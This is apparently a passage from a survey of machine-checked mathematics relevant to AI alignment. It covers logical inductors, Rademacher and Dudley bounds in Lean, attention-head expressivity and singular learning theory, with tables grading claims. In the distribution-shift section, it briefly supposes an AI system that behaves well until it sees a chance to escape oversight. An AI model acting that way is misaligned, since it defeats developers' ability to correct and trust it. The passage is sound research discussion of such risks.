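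**Non-dogmatism.** If Γ doesn't prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1. If Γ doesn't refute φ, then P_∞(φ) > 0. For the second part, suppose Γ doesn't refute φ but the price of φ falls to 0. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total and collect an unlimited number of shares, and φ would always be true in some plausible world.

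By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency, so a logical inductor over PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent. But for any computable function f, the price it assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n grows.

**Calibration.** Let a fast program list sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, each of which Γ proves or refutes, and choose rational numbers a < b. Give day i a weight wᵢ that is 0 unless Pᵢ(φᵢ) lies between a and b, and that rises continuously to 1 inside this range. Suppose the weights add up to infinity. Then the weighted share of theorems,

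Σᵢ≤ₙ wᵢ · Thm(φᵢ) / Σᵢ≤ₙ wᵢ

has a limit point in [a, b], where Thm(φᵢ) is 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if not. If the share converges, its limit is in [a, b].

The theorem guarantees only that the share of true sentences keeps returning close to the right range, not that it converges. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all sentences in a block have the same truth value, which no fast program can predict. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents, but after a block of 1,000 true sentences, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true.

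**Self-trust.** The market also gives expected values to uncertain quantities. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the expectation on day n is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) · Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ⁻¹ Pₙ("X > i/n")

Let f(n) be a day after n, given by a suitably fast program, and let pₙ be a probability. Let gₙ be 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is pₙ or less, rising continuously to 1 just above pₙ. Write 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if not. Then

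lim inf [ Eₙ(1(φₙ) · gₙ) − pₙ · Eₙ(gₙ) ] ≥ 0

Dividing by Eₙ(gₙ) gives the informal version of the theorem, that the market's current probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above p, is at least about p. The division is valid only when Eₙ(gₙ) stays away from 0. If the market's probability for such a later price shrinks to 0 as n grows, both terms also shrink to 0 and the theorem doesn't constrain the conditional probability.

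The cut-off must also be continuous. Let φₙ be "tomorrow's price for φₙ will be below 50 cents". If tomorrow's price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false. Today's price is close to 50 cents, so the market gives a probability of about a half that tomorrow's price will be below 50 cents. With a sharp cut-off at 50 cents, the first term would be about 0 and the second about 0.25, so the theorem would be false.

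### No usable rate

These are all statements about limits, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function bounds how long convergence takes. Suppose a program could compute, for every φ and ε, a day after which the price of φ is above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether φ is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether, for some ε, the price is ever 1 − ε or lower after the computed day. No program can decide provability for every sentence of a theory like PA.

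A second theorem is that changing a market's prices on finitely many days does not affect whether it is a logical inductor. A market could price every sentence at 0 for its first billion days and still be a logical inductor, so no test of finite length can show whether a system meets the criterion.

The algorithm in the existence proof allows more definite predictions, but they aren't encouraging. If it lists programs in order of length, a trader whose shortest program is 100 bits long comes after more than 10³⁰ others, and that trader makes no trades before day 10³⁰.

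### What a machine-checked version needs

There seems to be no machine-checked proof that logical inductors exist, nor a published attempt at one. The closest work concerns games between programs that can read each other's source code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) presents a Lean 4 development that limits the length of proof searches and uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. The paper also cites *ModalAgents*, a Lean development by Berns that covers modal agents like FairBot with unlimited proof searches, so at least part of that theory is now checked.

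The cases that the 2026 paper leaves open depend on whether a theory can prove, in length k or less, that a given false sentence has no proof of length k or less. A logical inductor doesn't need a short proof of such a claim, because a true one can always be proved by a long search through all the short proofs. If a fast program lists true claims of this kind, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches $1 as n grows.

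**Brouwer's theorem** has formal proofs in several proof assistants, including one in the Lean library of Bei and colleagues. John Harrison proved it in HOL Light, and Isabelle's analysis library contains a translation of his proof. Mizar also has a proof.

**Polynomial-time traders** are harder to formalize. Mathlib defines polynomial time on a Turing machine but has few theorems about it. People have done more work on running times in Isabelle and Rocq, because they proved the Cook–Levin theorem there. Listing all the traders also requires a program that runs other programs for a limited number of steps. Mathlib has a similar program, with a proof that it is computable, but it limits the size of the numbers involved instead of the number of steps.

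Most of the **logical syntax** has already been formalized. The existence theorem and the first three consequences need only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Formalized Formal Logic, the project behind the *Foundation* library, lists a Coq (now Rocq) development by Floris van Doorn that includes the completeness theorem for this logic. Self-trust also requires a theory with formulas that represent computable functions, because its sentences mention the market's own future prices. The proofs of Gödel's theorems in *Foundation* already use similar formulas.

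The definition of exploitation is short in Lean. In this uncompiled sketch, `plausible n` is the set of worlds plausible on day n, and `value n W` is the value of the trader's holdings in world `W`:

```lean
def Exploits {World : Type*} (plausible : ℕ → Set World)
    (value : ℕ → World → ℝ) : Prop :=
  let V := {x : ℝ | ∃ n, ∃ W ∈ plausible n, value n W = x}
  BddBelow V ∧ ¬ BddAbove V
```

If the deductive process ever becomes inconsistent, no world is plausible from that day on. The set `V` then contains values from only finitely many days, so it is bounded above, and no trader exploits any market. Every market is then a logical inductor over an inconsistent theory, even one whose prices jump between 0 and 1 forever, so the convergence theorem is false without the assumption that Γ is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues state this assumption once, at the start of their section on properties,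 but a Lean version would have to repeat it in each theorem that needs it.

Most of the labor would be in showing that particular traders are efficiently computable. The trader in the convergence proof keeps track of its holdings, Hₙ. Let bₙ and sₙ be numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how low and how high today's price is. The printed rule amounts to

Hₙ = Hₙ₋₁ + (1 − Hₙ₋₁) · bₙ − Hₙ₋₁ · sₙ

The previous holdings appear three times in the rule. If Lean stored formulas as ordinary expression trees, the formula would triple in length each day, and by day 30 it would contain tens of trillions of copies of the first day's holdings. The trader would then not be efficiently computable. The paper avoids this by writing the strategy as a list of definitions, each of which can refer to earlier ones. Rewriting this rule as Hₙ = Hₙ₋₁ · (1 − bₙ − sₙ) + bₙ also works, because the previous holdings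 then appear only once.

A first Lean version could leave out polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their framework works with other classes of traders if an algorithm can list them. The existence theorem could therefore be stated for any such list, and the convergence theorem for any such list that contains the traders used in its proof. Irving made a similar choice in the debate proof by counting oracle queries instead of running time.

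### Results quoted from memory

Some results about logical induction also circulate without a published proof. According to one that commenters cite in an online discussion of the paper, a market that used the coherent limiting prices P_∞ from the first day on would not be a logical inductor, because some trader could exploit it.

A simpler market shows how coherent prices can be exploited. Let b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on be sentences whose truth values the theory does not constrain, and suppose the market always prices them as independent flips of a fair coin. On day n, a trader buys one share of "b₁ and b₂ and … and bₙ" for 1/2ⁿ dollars. It spends less than $1 in total. The world where every bᵢ is true always remains plausible, and in that world the trader's shares are worth n dollars after n days, so the trader exploits the market. The trader that exploits P_∞ needs a more sophisticated strategy,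 because P_∞ gives a positive probability to all the bᵢ being true.

One commenter described unpublished work on a relaxed criterion, "weak logical induction", that fixed prices can satisfy. The commenter also defined a "universal" inductor as a rule for setting prices that meets the criterion for every deductive process. A rule made for only one process could have the answers built in instead of reaching them by induction. The result, which the commenter credited mostly to Sam Eisenstat, is that every universal weak inductor is also a logical inductor in the original sense. The commenter was recalling the theorem from memory and warned that it might have needed further technical assumptions.

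A universal inductor is easy to define precisely. It is a function from the deductive process's output so far to today's prices, and the 2016 algorithm is already one, since its prices on day n depend only on D₁ to Dₙ. But the discussion doesn't define the weak criterion, so nobody could state the theorem in Lean from it, even with `sorry` in place of the proof. The result may well be correct, but until someone publishes the definition and the assumptions, other researchers can't check it or safely build on it.

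### Good reasoning with limited computation

The 2016 paper's broadest claim is that the criterion "captures a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" about logic. Garrabrant and colleagues support it with a list of 17 properties that they and earlier writers wanted from a reasoner. They designed the algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. They compare this argument to the one for ordinary probability theory, where many good properties also follow from a rule against accepting sure losses.

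This is evidence for the claim, since nobody built the other ten properties into the definition. But "good reasoning" has no independent definition that a theorem could refer to, and the list includes properties that the algorithm lacks. It isn't efficient, and it can't concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. It also doesn't become certain of every true general law as it sees more instances, though no computable method with coherent limits can. The result about P_∞ also counts against the claim, because a reasoner who started with the final probabilities would fail a test that a slower learner passes.

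Another of the 17 properties is giving sensible answers about impossible suppositions, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Functional decision theory needs such answers. Garrabrant and colleagues count this property among their open problems, and the paper's theorem on conditioning does not guarantee it. The theorem shows that if a logical inductor over Γ conditions its prices on a sentence ψ, the new prices form a logical inductor over Γ together with ψ. But if Γ refutes ψ, the combined theory is inconsistent, and every market qualifies as a logical inductor over it.

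Garrabrant et al. also hope that logical inductors will help scientists design reliable AI systems, much as some practical learning methods approximate Bayesian inference. Someone would have to show that a practical system approximates a logical inductor closely enough to inherit its properties within a known time. The result on waiting times rules out a computable guarantee that covers every theorem, though guarantees for narrower classes of sentences may be possible.

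### Grades

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every deductive process has a computable logical inductor | Statable now | The statement needs propositional logic and polynomial time, and Lean has Brouwer's theorem for the proof |
| The prices of a logical inductor converge | Statable now | The statement must assume a consistent theory |
| Limiting prices are 0 or 1 only for sentences that the theory settles | Statable now | The statement involves only limits and provability |
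| Logical inductors are calibrated | Statable now | The share of theorems need only have a limit point in the range |
| Logical inductors trust their later prices | Statable now | The theory needs formulas for the market's own prices, and the cut-off must be continuous |
| No computable function bounds the wait for theorems to reach a high price | Statable now | Mathlib defines computable functions |
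| Universal weak inductors are logical inductors | Informal | The weak criterion has no published definition |
| The criterion captures part of good reasoning | Informal | "Good reasoning" has no agreed definition |
| Logical induction will help people build reliable AI systems | Informal | No theorem connects a practical system to a logical inductor |

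## Probability and statistical learning theory in proof assistants

Statistical learning theory studies how well a rule fitted to a sample will perform on new data, which developers also want to know when they test an AI system before release. It gives guarantees for a stated number of examples, whereas the guarantees for logical inductors hold only in the limit, after a wait that nobody can compute in general. The theorems of statistical learning theory depend on a large body of probability theory, and proof assistants now contain most of what the basic results need.

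### Probability in the libraries

Modern probability rests on measure theory, which assigns probabilities to sets of outcomes even when there are infinitely many outcomes. Mathlib has had the basics since about 2019, according to Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*. More advanced topics reached Lean and Isabelle at different times:

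| Topic | Lean | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | In Mathlib, added after December 2023 | 2014 |
| Strong law of large numbers | In Mathlib by early 2025 | 2021 |
| Martingales | Discrete time, 2023 | Discrete and continuous time |
| McDiarmid's inequality | 2025, outside Mathlib | 2023 |
| Brownian motion | December 2025, with the move into Mathlib under way | In progress in late 2025 |
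| Itô calculus | June 2026, outside Mathlib | None as of June 2026 |

By the central limit theorem, the sum of n independent random quantities with the same distribution and a finite variance approaches a normal distribution as n grows, after subtracting the sum's mean and dividing by √n. *A formally verified proof of the Central Limit Theorem* (2014) describes an Isabelle proof by Jeremy Avigad, Johannes Hölzl and Luke Serafin. The proof uses characteristic functions, which turn sums of independent quantities into products. In December 2023, Rémy Degenne named these functions as the main piece Mathlib lacked, in reply to a question from Dekker (2023) in *Status of the Central limit theorem*. Mathlib's documentation page *Central limit theorem* now lists the theorem for real-valued quantities. The theorem doesn't bound the error for any particular n, as Berry–Esseen bounds do. Yan, in *ProbabilityApproximation*,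 proved several of these bounds in Lean with ChatGPT 5.6.

Mathlib also has conditional expectation (the average of a quantity given partial information) and martingales (processes whose expected next value is always the current one). *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) describes about 10,000 lines of code on Markov kernels, another basic tool. A Markov kernel assigns a probability distribution to each input, and is unrelated to the kernel that checks proofs. In the paper's example, the probability of good weather tomorrow is 0.8 if today's weather is good and 0.4 if it is bad. Applying the kernel twice gives a probability of 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.72 for good weather two days after a good day. In a Markov decision process, the transition rule and each policy are Markov kernels.

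Concentration inequalities bound the probability that a random quantity is far from its average. Isabelle had Hoeffding's inequality, the standard one for averages of bounded quantities, by the late 2010s. In 2025, Reynald Affeldt and colleagues proved it in Rocq, and Degenne added a version for martingales to Mathlib.

In *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025), Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues constructed Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate periods are independent and normally distributed. *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (2026) builds on their work with a theory of integrals along such paths, apparently the first in any proof assistant. By November, *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) also covered stochastic differential equations. Researchers sometimes approximate neural network training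 with such equations, so these libraries could support theorems about training as well as finance.

Much of this material is still outside Mathlib, in separate projects that a user would have to combine. As of October 2025, Mathlib defined Kullback–Leibler divergence but had few theorems about it and no general theory of entropy. Its central limit theorem covers only one dimension.

### A bound for every predictor at once

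A model's average loss on its training data usually understates its loss on new data, because training fits the model to that data. Learning theory handles this by bounding the gap for every model that training could have produced.

The first machine-checked bounds of this kind covered small classes of models. In 2019, Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart proved one in Rocq for finite classes and applied it to small neural networks. In 2021, Joseph Tassarotti and colleagues proved in Lean that decision stumps, which classify a number by comparing it with a threshold, are "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable: enough examples make the chance of a large error as small as desired. They also had to prove that the learning algorithm's output has well-defined probabilities, which textbooks often assume.

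Sonoda and colleagues proved a much more general bound. Let F be a class of functions with values between −b and b, such as the losses of different models, and let x₁, …, xₙ be independent draws from one distribution. The largest gap between a sample average and the true average is

G = sup_f |(1/n) Σₖ f(xₖ) − E f(x)|

where sup_f is the least upper bound over all f in F. The theorem bounds G by measuring how well F can match random noise. Give each example a sign σₖ, which is 1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of F is the average, over all 2ⁿ patterns of signs, of

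sup_f |(1/n) Σₖ σₖ f(xₖ)|

Averaging this over samples gives the Rademacher complexity R.

For two examples and a class F with only the constant function 1, the four sign patterns give 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the complexity is 1/2. If F can match every pattern with values of 1 and −1, all four give 1, so the complexity is 1. As the sample grows, the complexity of the constant class falls towards 0, but it stays at 1 for a class that can still match every pattern.

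The first half of the proof, called symmetrization, shows that the average of G is at most 2R:

1. Draw a second, imaginary sample x₁′, …, xₙ′. For each f, the true average is the expected average on this sample, so replacing it with the actual average on the second sample can't lower the expected value of the largest gap.
2. The gap is now the largest value of |(1/n) Σₖ (f(xₖ) − f(xₖ′))|. Swapping xₖ and xₖ′ reverses the sign of one term. Both come from the same distribution, so the swap doesn't change the expected value.
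3. The expected value therefore stays the same if each term gets a random sign.
4. Splitting the sum into its two samples gives two copies of R.

This controls only the average of G, and an unlucky sample could still have a large gap. McDiarmid's inequality rules this out with high probability. It applies to any function of independent inputs that changes little when one input changes. Replacing one example changes G by at most 2b/n, so the inequality gives

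P(G ≥ 2R + ε) ≤ exp(−nε²/(2b²))

For example, suppose a spam filter turns each email into a list of numbers x with Euclidean length at most 1. It computes a score w · x, where the weights w also have length at most 1. The label y is 1 for spam and −1 for other email, and the loss is 1 − y(w · x), which lies between 0 and 2. The constant 1 cancels when we compare averages, so we only need the complexity of the functions w · (yx). Sonoda and colleagues proved that the complexity of linear functions like these is at most 1/√n.

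With 10,000 emails, 2R is at most 0.02. Setting the right side of the bound to 1% with b = 1 gives ε ≈ 0.030. So with probability at least 99%, the gap is below about 0.05 for every choice of weights. If the filter's average loss is 0.30 in training, it is below about 0.35 on new emails from the same source. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features in each email.

The supremum caused much of the work in Lean because it ranges over uncountably many possible weights, and the supremum of uncountably many random quantities may not have well-defined probabilities. Sonoda and colleagues first proved the theorem for countable classes. They then extended it to classes whose functions vary continuously with parameters that have a countable dense subset. Real weights have one because every real weight is a limit of rational ones. The extension also requires the true averages to vary continuously,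 which they proved from the bound b. They found no textbook that states all these conditions together.

Their result for linear functions covers the spam filter because its loss is linear in the score. Squared error would need another standard inequality, which they left for future work.

### Sharper bounds and a misplaced quantifier

The bound for linear functions shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) presents a Lean library for methods that reach rates near 1/n in some problems. These methods consider only functions close to the true one, because a good fit rules out the rest of the class.

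One of their main results is Gaussian Lipschitz concentration. Let X be a list of n independent standard normal numbers, and suppose that moving X by a distance r changes f(X) by at most Lr. Then

P(|f(X) − E f(X)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2L²))

The bound doesn't depend on n. A list of a million such numbers has a Euclidean length of about 1,000, and with probability above 99.9% the length is within 4 of its mean.

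They also proved Dudley's entropy integral theorem, which bounds the expected maximum of a family of random quantities X_t:

E[sup_t X_t] ≤ 12√2 · σ · ∫₀ᴰ √(ln N(ε)) dε

Here N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover the set of indices t, and D is at least the set's diameter. The number σ limits how much X_s and X_t differ relative to the distance between s and t. The proof approximates each index by points from increasingly fine finite grids and adds up the differences in X from each point to the next.

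The theorem assumes that X_t varies continuously with t, and it would be false without some such condition. For example, let U be a random point between 0 and 1, and let X_t be 1 if t = U and 0 otherwise. Each X_t is 0 with probability 1, so we can bring the right side as close to 0 as we like by shrinking σ, but the maximum is always 1.

The theorem also assumes that the average of exp(λ(X_s − X_t)) is finite for every λ. The library's condition on σ requires this average to stay below a certain limit, but Lean assigns the value 0 to an infinite average, as in the false version of the quantilizer bound. Without the extra assumption, quantities with extreme outliers would satisfy the condition.

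The library's main application is least-squares regression, which fits a function by minimizing squared error. If the function is linear, the noise has variance σ², and the n inputs span r dimensions, the average squared error should be at most C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − exp(−C₂r), where C₁ and C₂ are the same for every problem.

As printed, the Lean theorem doesn't establish a rate, because its quantifiers are in the wrong order. "There exist C₁ and C₂" comes after the sample size, the data and the estimator, so the constants may depend on all of them. The same conclusion would hold for a method that ignores the data and always predicts one million, because C₁ could be large enough to cover its error. The proof probably does give fixed constants, since it uses a general error bound with explicit ones.

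Zhang and colleagues produced about 30,000 lines of Lean in roughly 500 hours of supervised work with Claude Opus 4.5. People planned the proofs and divided them into lemmas, and Claude wrote most of the code. Claude proved about 15% of the results alone, 30% from a sketch and 40% from a complete proof in ordinary language. The remaining 15% needed a person to intervene.

Three of the statements the AI system tried to prove were false. It kept leaving `sorry` in the proofs and proposing larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. The kernel would never have accepted a proof of these statements. It did accept the proof of the regression theorem, which is true.

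Zhang and colleagues also list technical assumptions that textbooks usually omit from the general error bound. The bound involves the supremum of |(1/n) Σₖ wₖh(xₖ)|, where wₖ is the noise, over functions h whose root-mean-square size on the data is at most some u. The Lean theorem assumes that this supremum and its average are finite, and that some function has size exactly u.

The textbooks seem right to leave these assumptions out. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the supremum is at most u times the root-mean-square size of the noise, which has a finite average. The theorem assumes that scaling down a function in the class gives another function in the class. So if no function has size exactly u, all are smaller, and the error is within the bound. If these short arguments were added to the Lean proof, later users would not have to check the assumptions themselves.

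### How many attention heads a function needs

These theorems treat a model as an arbitrary function from a class. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) instead studies part of the transformer, the architecture most language models use. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors from different positions in the input, and a layer adds the results of several heads. The paper's Lean theorems, from October 2026, determine how many heads a single layer needs to compute certain functions of n bits exactly.

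The model reads the bits and compares a weighted sum of the layer's output with a threshold. Each weight in a head's average is the exponential of a score, divided by the sum of all the exponentials. For a bit x, exp(κ + ax) equals exp(κ) · (1 + (exp(a) − 1)x), because x is 0 or 1. Every head therefore contributes a ratio of two linear expressions:

(A · x + b) / (C · x + d)

With H heads, the final score is a constant plus H ratios, each with a positive denominator. Multiplying the score by all the denominators gives a polynomial of degree at most H with the same sign. So a function that needs a polynomial of degree 5 to separate its 1s from its 0s needs at least five heads.

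With one head, the polynomial is linear, so the model can't compute whether exactly one of two bits is 1. The polynomial would have to be positive at (0, 1) and (1, 0) but not at (0, 0) or (1, 1). This is impossible because a linear polynomial's values at the first two points have the same sum as its values at the other two.

For functions that depend only on how many bits are 1, the minimum number of heads equals the number of times the output changes as that count rises from 0 to n. A majority vote needs one head because its output changes once, while parity, which is 1 when the count is odd, needs n heads because its output changes at every step. The polynomial bound isn't always exact, since one ten-bit function needs only a polynomial of degree 2 but at least three heads.

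GPT-5.6 Sol found most of these results in about nine and a half hours without human help, then wrote the Lean version in another 22 minutes. Researchers had carefully specified the question and later checked that the Lean statements matched the intended claims. They also started a separate search that found the ten-bit example.

The model has one attention layer, exact real-valued parameters and no limit on the length of its vectors. It lacks the feed-forward networks that follow attention in ordinary transformers. This omission matters because one head can average the bits, and a feed-forward network can then compute their parity from the average. The theorems also concern what the model can compute with some choice of parameters, which training may never find.

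### What alignment arguments need beyond this

Proof assistants can now check bounds for independent samples and a fixed class of functions, but these bounds often give weak guarantees for large models. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters belongs to a finite class with 2^(16 billion) members. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.2 trillion independent examples to keep the true average loss within 0.05 of the training loss for the whole class. The Rademacher bound is similarly weak. If a network can match any pattern of signs, R equals b and the bound allows a gap of 2b, which is already the largest gap possible for any class.

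Alignment arguments also concern distribution shift, which by the standard definition means that the inputs in use come from a different distribution than the training inputs. Exact bounds exist for its effect on loss. If no set of inputs is more than C times as likely in use as in training, the expected loss in use is at most C times the expected loss in training, by the same one-line proof as the quantilizer bound. A failure rate of 0.1% in training then becomes at most C/10 percent in use.

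Nobody knows C for a real system, and it may be infinite. An AI system might behave well until it sees a real opportunity to escape oversight. If no such opportunity could arise in training, the bound gives no information about what the system would do if one arose later. An agent's actions also affect which inputs it receives, so their distribution may depend on the system that training produces.

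A bound for a whole class holds whichever model training finds, but alignment arguments often depend on which one it is. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, is a precisely defined algorithm that adjusts the parameters step by step using randomly chosen examples, so its result is a random variable that can be defined in Lean. One could then state that it reaches a loss below 0.1 with probability 99%, though proving this for a large network is far beyond current theory. Machine-checked convergence proofs exist for simpler algorithms such as Q-learning.

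Loss on a given distribution is easy to define, but there is no standard way to define, in terms of a network's parameters or outputs, whether it has a goal or is deceiving its developers.

### Grades

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The generalization bound by Rademacher complexity | Checked | The Lean proof covers bounded functions that vary continuously with their parameters |
| Dudley's entropy integral theorem | Checked | The Lean proof assumes continuity and finite averages |
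| Parity of n bits needs exactly n heads in one attention-only layer | Checked | The Lean proof allows any real parameters |
| Least-squares regression has error of order σ²r/n | Statable now | The constants must come before the data and the sample size |
| Expected loss grows at most C-fold under a limited distribution shift | Statable now | The proof is the same as for quantilizers |
| Training a given network reaches a given loss with high probability | Statable now | The algorithm is exact, but nobody has a proof for large networks |
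| A model that behaves well in training has the intended goal | Informal | No agreed definition connects a network to its goals |

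## Singular learning theory

The Rademacher bound covers every function that a model can compute, but it ignores how many parameter settings produce each one. In a neural network, these numbers can differ greatly. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe began developing in the late 1990s, studies Bayesian learning in such models. Some alignment researchers hope to use it to detect when a network acquires new abilities or goals during training. The theory's central theorem is exact, but its proof depends on a difficult result in geometry, and its link to ordinary training is still a conjecture.

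### Why neural networks are singular

The smallest example is a network with two weights, which multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂. It predicts w₁w₂x, so the weights (2, 3) and (6, 1) give the same function. Suppose the true output is pure noise, unrelated to x. The best prediction is then 0, which the network gives whenever w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0. These settings form a cross, and the point where its two lines meet is a singularity.

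Classical statistics assumes a single best parameter setting. It approximates the posterior, the distribution over parameters given the data, by a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of n times the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how quickly the predicted distribution changes as the parameters change. If the noise is standard normal and x² averages 1, this network's matrix has rows (w₂², w₁w₂) and (w₁w₂, w₁²). Its determinant is w₁²w₂² − (w₁w₂)², which is 0 for all w₁ and w₂, so the matrix has no inverse and the method fails.

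*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) defines a model as regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite. All other models are singular, including neural networks, mixtures of normal distributions and hidden Markov models. In practice, deep networks are far from regular. According to *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024), the matrix of second derivatives of a deep network's loss near the trained parameters generally has a rank far below the number of parameters.

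### The free-energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior density φ over a set W of parameters with d dimensions. After n examples, each parameter w has an average loss Lₙ(w), the mean of −log p(Xᵢ | w). The free energy is

F = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

It is low when a large share of the prior fits the data well. Let w₀ be a parameter with the lowest possible expected loss. Watanabe's theorem is

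F = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ

Here λ, the learning coefficient, is a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number from 1 to d, and Rₙ is a random term whose distribution approaches a limit as n grows. In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the standard penalty of half the parameter count times log n.

The same λ determines how well the learner predicts. *Dead Directions* (2026) restates Watanabe's result that the expected loss on new data exceeds the minimum by about λ/n, where n is the number of examples. With λ = 50 and 10,000 examples, the excess is about 0.005.

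The 2012 paper lists four conditions for the theorem:

1. W is compact, has a nonempty interior, and has a boundary given by analytic functions, which are functions that equal a convergent power series near every point.
2. The prior is a non-negative analytic function times a positive smooth one.
3. The function f(x, w) = log(p(x | w₀)/p(x | w)) varies analytically with w, and its sixth moments are finite.
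4. Near the best parameters, the mean of f is at least c times the mean of f², for some constant c > 0.

Watanabe also assumes that the examples are independent, that some best parameter lies in the interior of W, and that all the best parameters give the same distribution.

The theorem requires the loss to be analytic in the weights, not just smooth. If the excess loss is exp(−1/w²), which is smooth but not analytic at 0, the penalty grows like ½ log log n, which is too slow for any positive λ. Networks with tanh or GELU activations are analytic in their weights, but ReLU has a kink at 0, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover ReLU networks.

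In Lean, the first condition must define W with non-strict inequalities. Strict ones would define an open set, and a nonempty open set can't be compact, so the theorem would be vacuously true.

### Two examples of λ

Let K(w) be the excess expected loss, which is 0 at the best parameters. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) defines λ through the zeta function of learning theory:

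ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)ᶻ φ(w) dw

The integral converges when z has a positive real part. The function extends to the whole complex plane except for isolated poles, where it becomes infinite. The largest pole is −λ, and its order is m.

| | K = w₁² + w₂² | K = w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Uniform on the disc of radius 1 | Uniform on the square from −1 to 1 |
| ζ(z) | 1/(z + 1) | 1/(2z + 1)² |
| λ and m | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 2 |
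| Share of the prior with K ≤ 0.0001 | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| λ log n − (m − 1) log log n for n = 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 4.3 |

Polar coordinates give the first zeta function. The second integral splits into two factors of 1/(2z + 1), one for each weight, so its pole has order 2. The second K is the excess loss of the two-weight network up to a constant factor, which doesn't affect λ or m. Both models have two parameters, but the second has a smaller penalty because far more of its prior probability lies on parameters that are close to optimal.

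### Where resolution of singularities enters

The second example was easy because K is a monomial, a product of powers of the coordinates. Resolution of singularities makes every case look like this. For any analytic K ≥ 0, Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem provides a change of variables w = g(u), possibly in several overlapping pieces called charts, with

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

In each chart, the prior times the volume factor of g becomes a positive function times |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|. The zeta function then reduces to integrals such as

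∫₀¹ u^(2kz + h) du = 1/(2kz + h + 1)

which has a pole at −(h + 1)/(2k). So λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all coordinates and charts, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one chart that share this value.

In one chart, w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂, so K = w₁² + w₂² becomes u₁²(1 + u₂²) and the area factor is |u₁|. The factor 1 + u₂² is never 0, so it creates no pole. For u₁, k = 1 and h = 1, which again gives λ = 1.

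Watanabe's 2012 paper works through a harder case from a neural network with three parameters, K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Its resolution has four charts. One of them replaces c by ab(bc − 1), and Lean can check the resulting formula with a single tactic:

```lean
example (a b c : ℝ) :
    (a * b + a * b * (b * c - 1)) ^ 2 + a ^ 2 * b ^ 4
      = a ^ 2 * b ^ 4 * (c ^ 2 + 1) := by
  ring
```

The volume factor in this chart is |ab²|, so b contributes (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. No coordinate in any chart gives a smaller value, so λ = 3/4, which is half the value for a regular model with three parameters.

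The proof of the free-energy formula also has to control the difference between the sample and the true distribution. Write uᵏ for u₁^(k₁) ⋯ u_d^(k_d), and Kₙ for the excess loss on the sample. After the change of variables,

nKₙ(g(u)) = n(uᵏ)² − √n · uᵏ · ξₙ(u)

where ξₙ is a random function with mean 0. Because uᵏ appears in both terms, the noise is never much larger than the excess loss it competes with. To find the limit of Rₙ, the proof then shows that ξₙ converges, as a whole function, to a Gaussian process.

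### Resolution of singularities in Lean

Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked proof of Hironaka's theorem for real analytic functions. On December 6, 2026, *Resolutions* (Bhatt and Kollár) made public about 4.5 million lines of Lean from an anonymous sender, which prove a closely related result, resolution of singularities in positive and mixed characteristic. Hironaka's methods don't work in positive characteristic p, where adding p copies of 1 gives 0, and mathematicians had previously reached only dimension three. Bhatt and Kollár compiled the code over several days and claim no part in the mathematics.

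According to 凤凰网's *62年菲奖级难题“奇点消解”突破！450万行神秘代码，已通过验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, volunteers found no `sorry` in the code, and the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Riccardo Brasca connected the code to a statement of the problem in Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures, and the two matched. One volunteer rebuilt all 38,409 modules without errors. By December 8, nobody had finished a full check with an independent kernel, and no mathematician yet understood the proof in detail.

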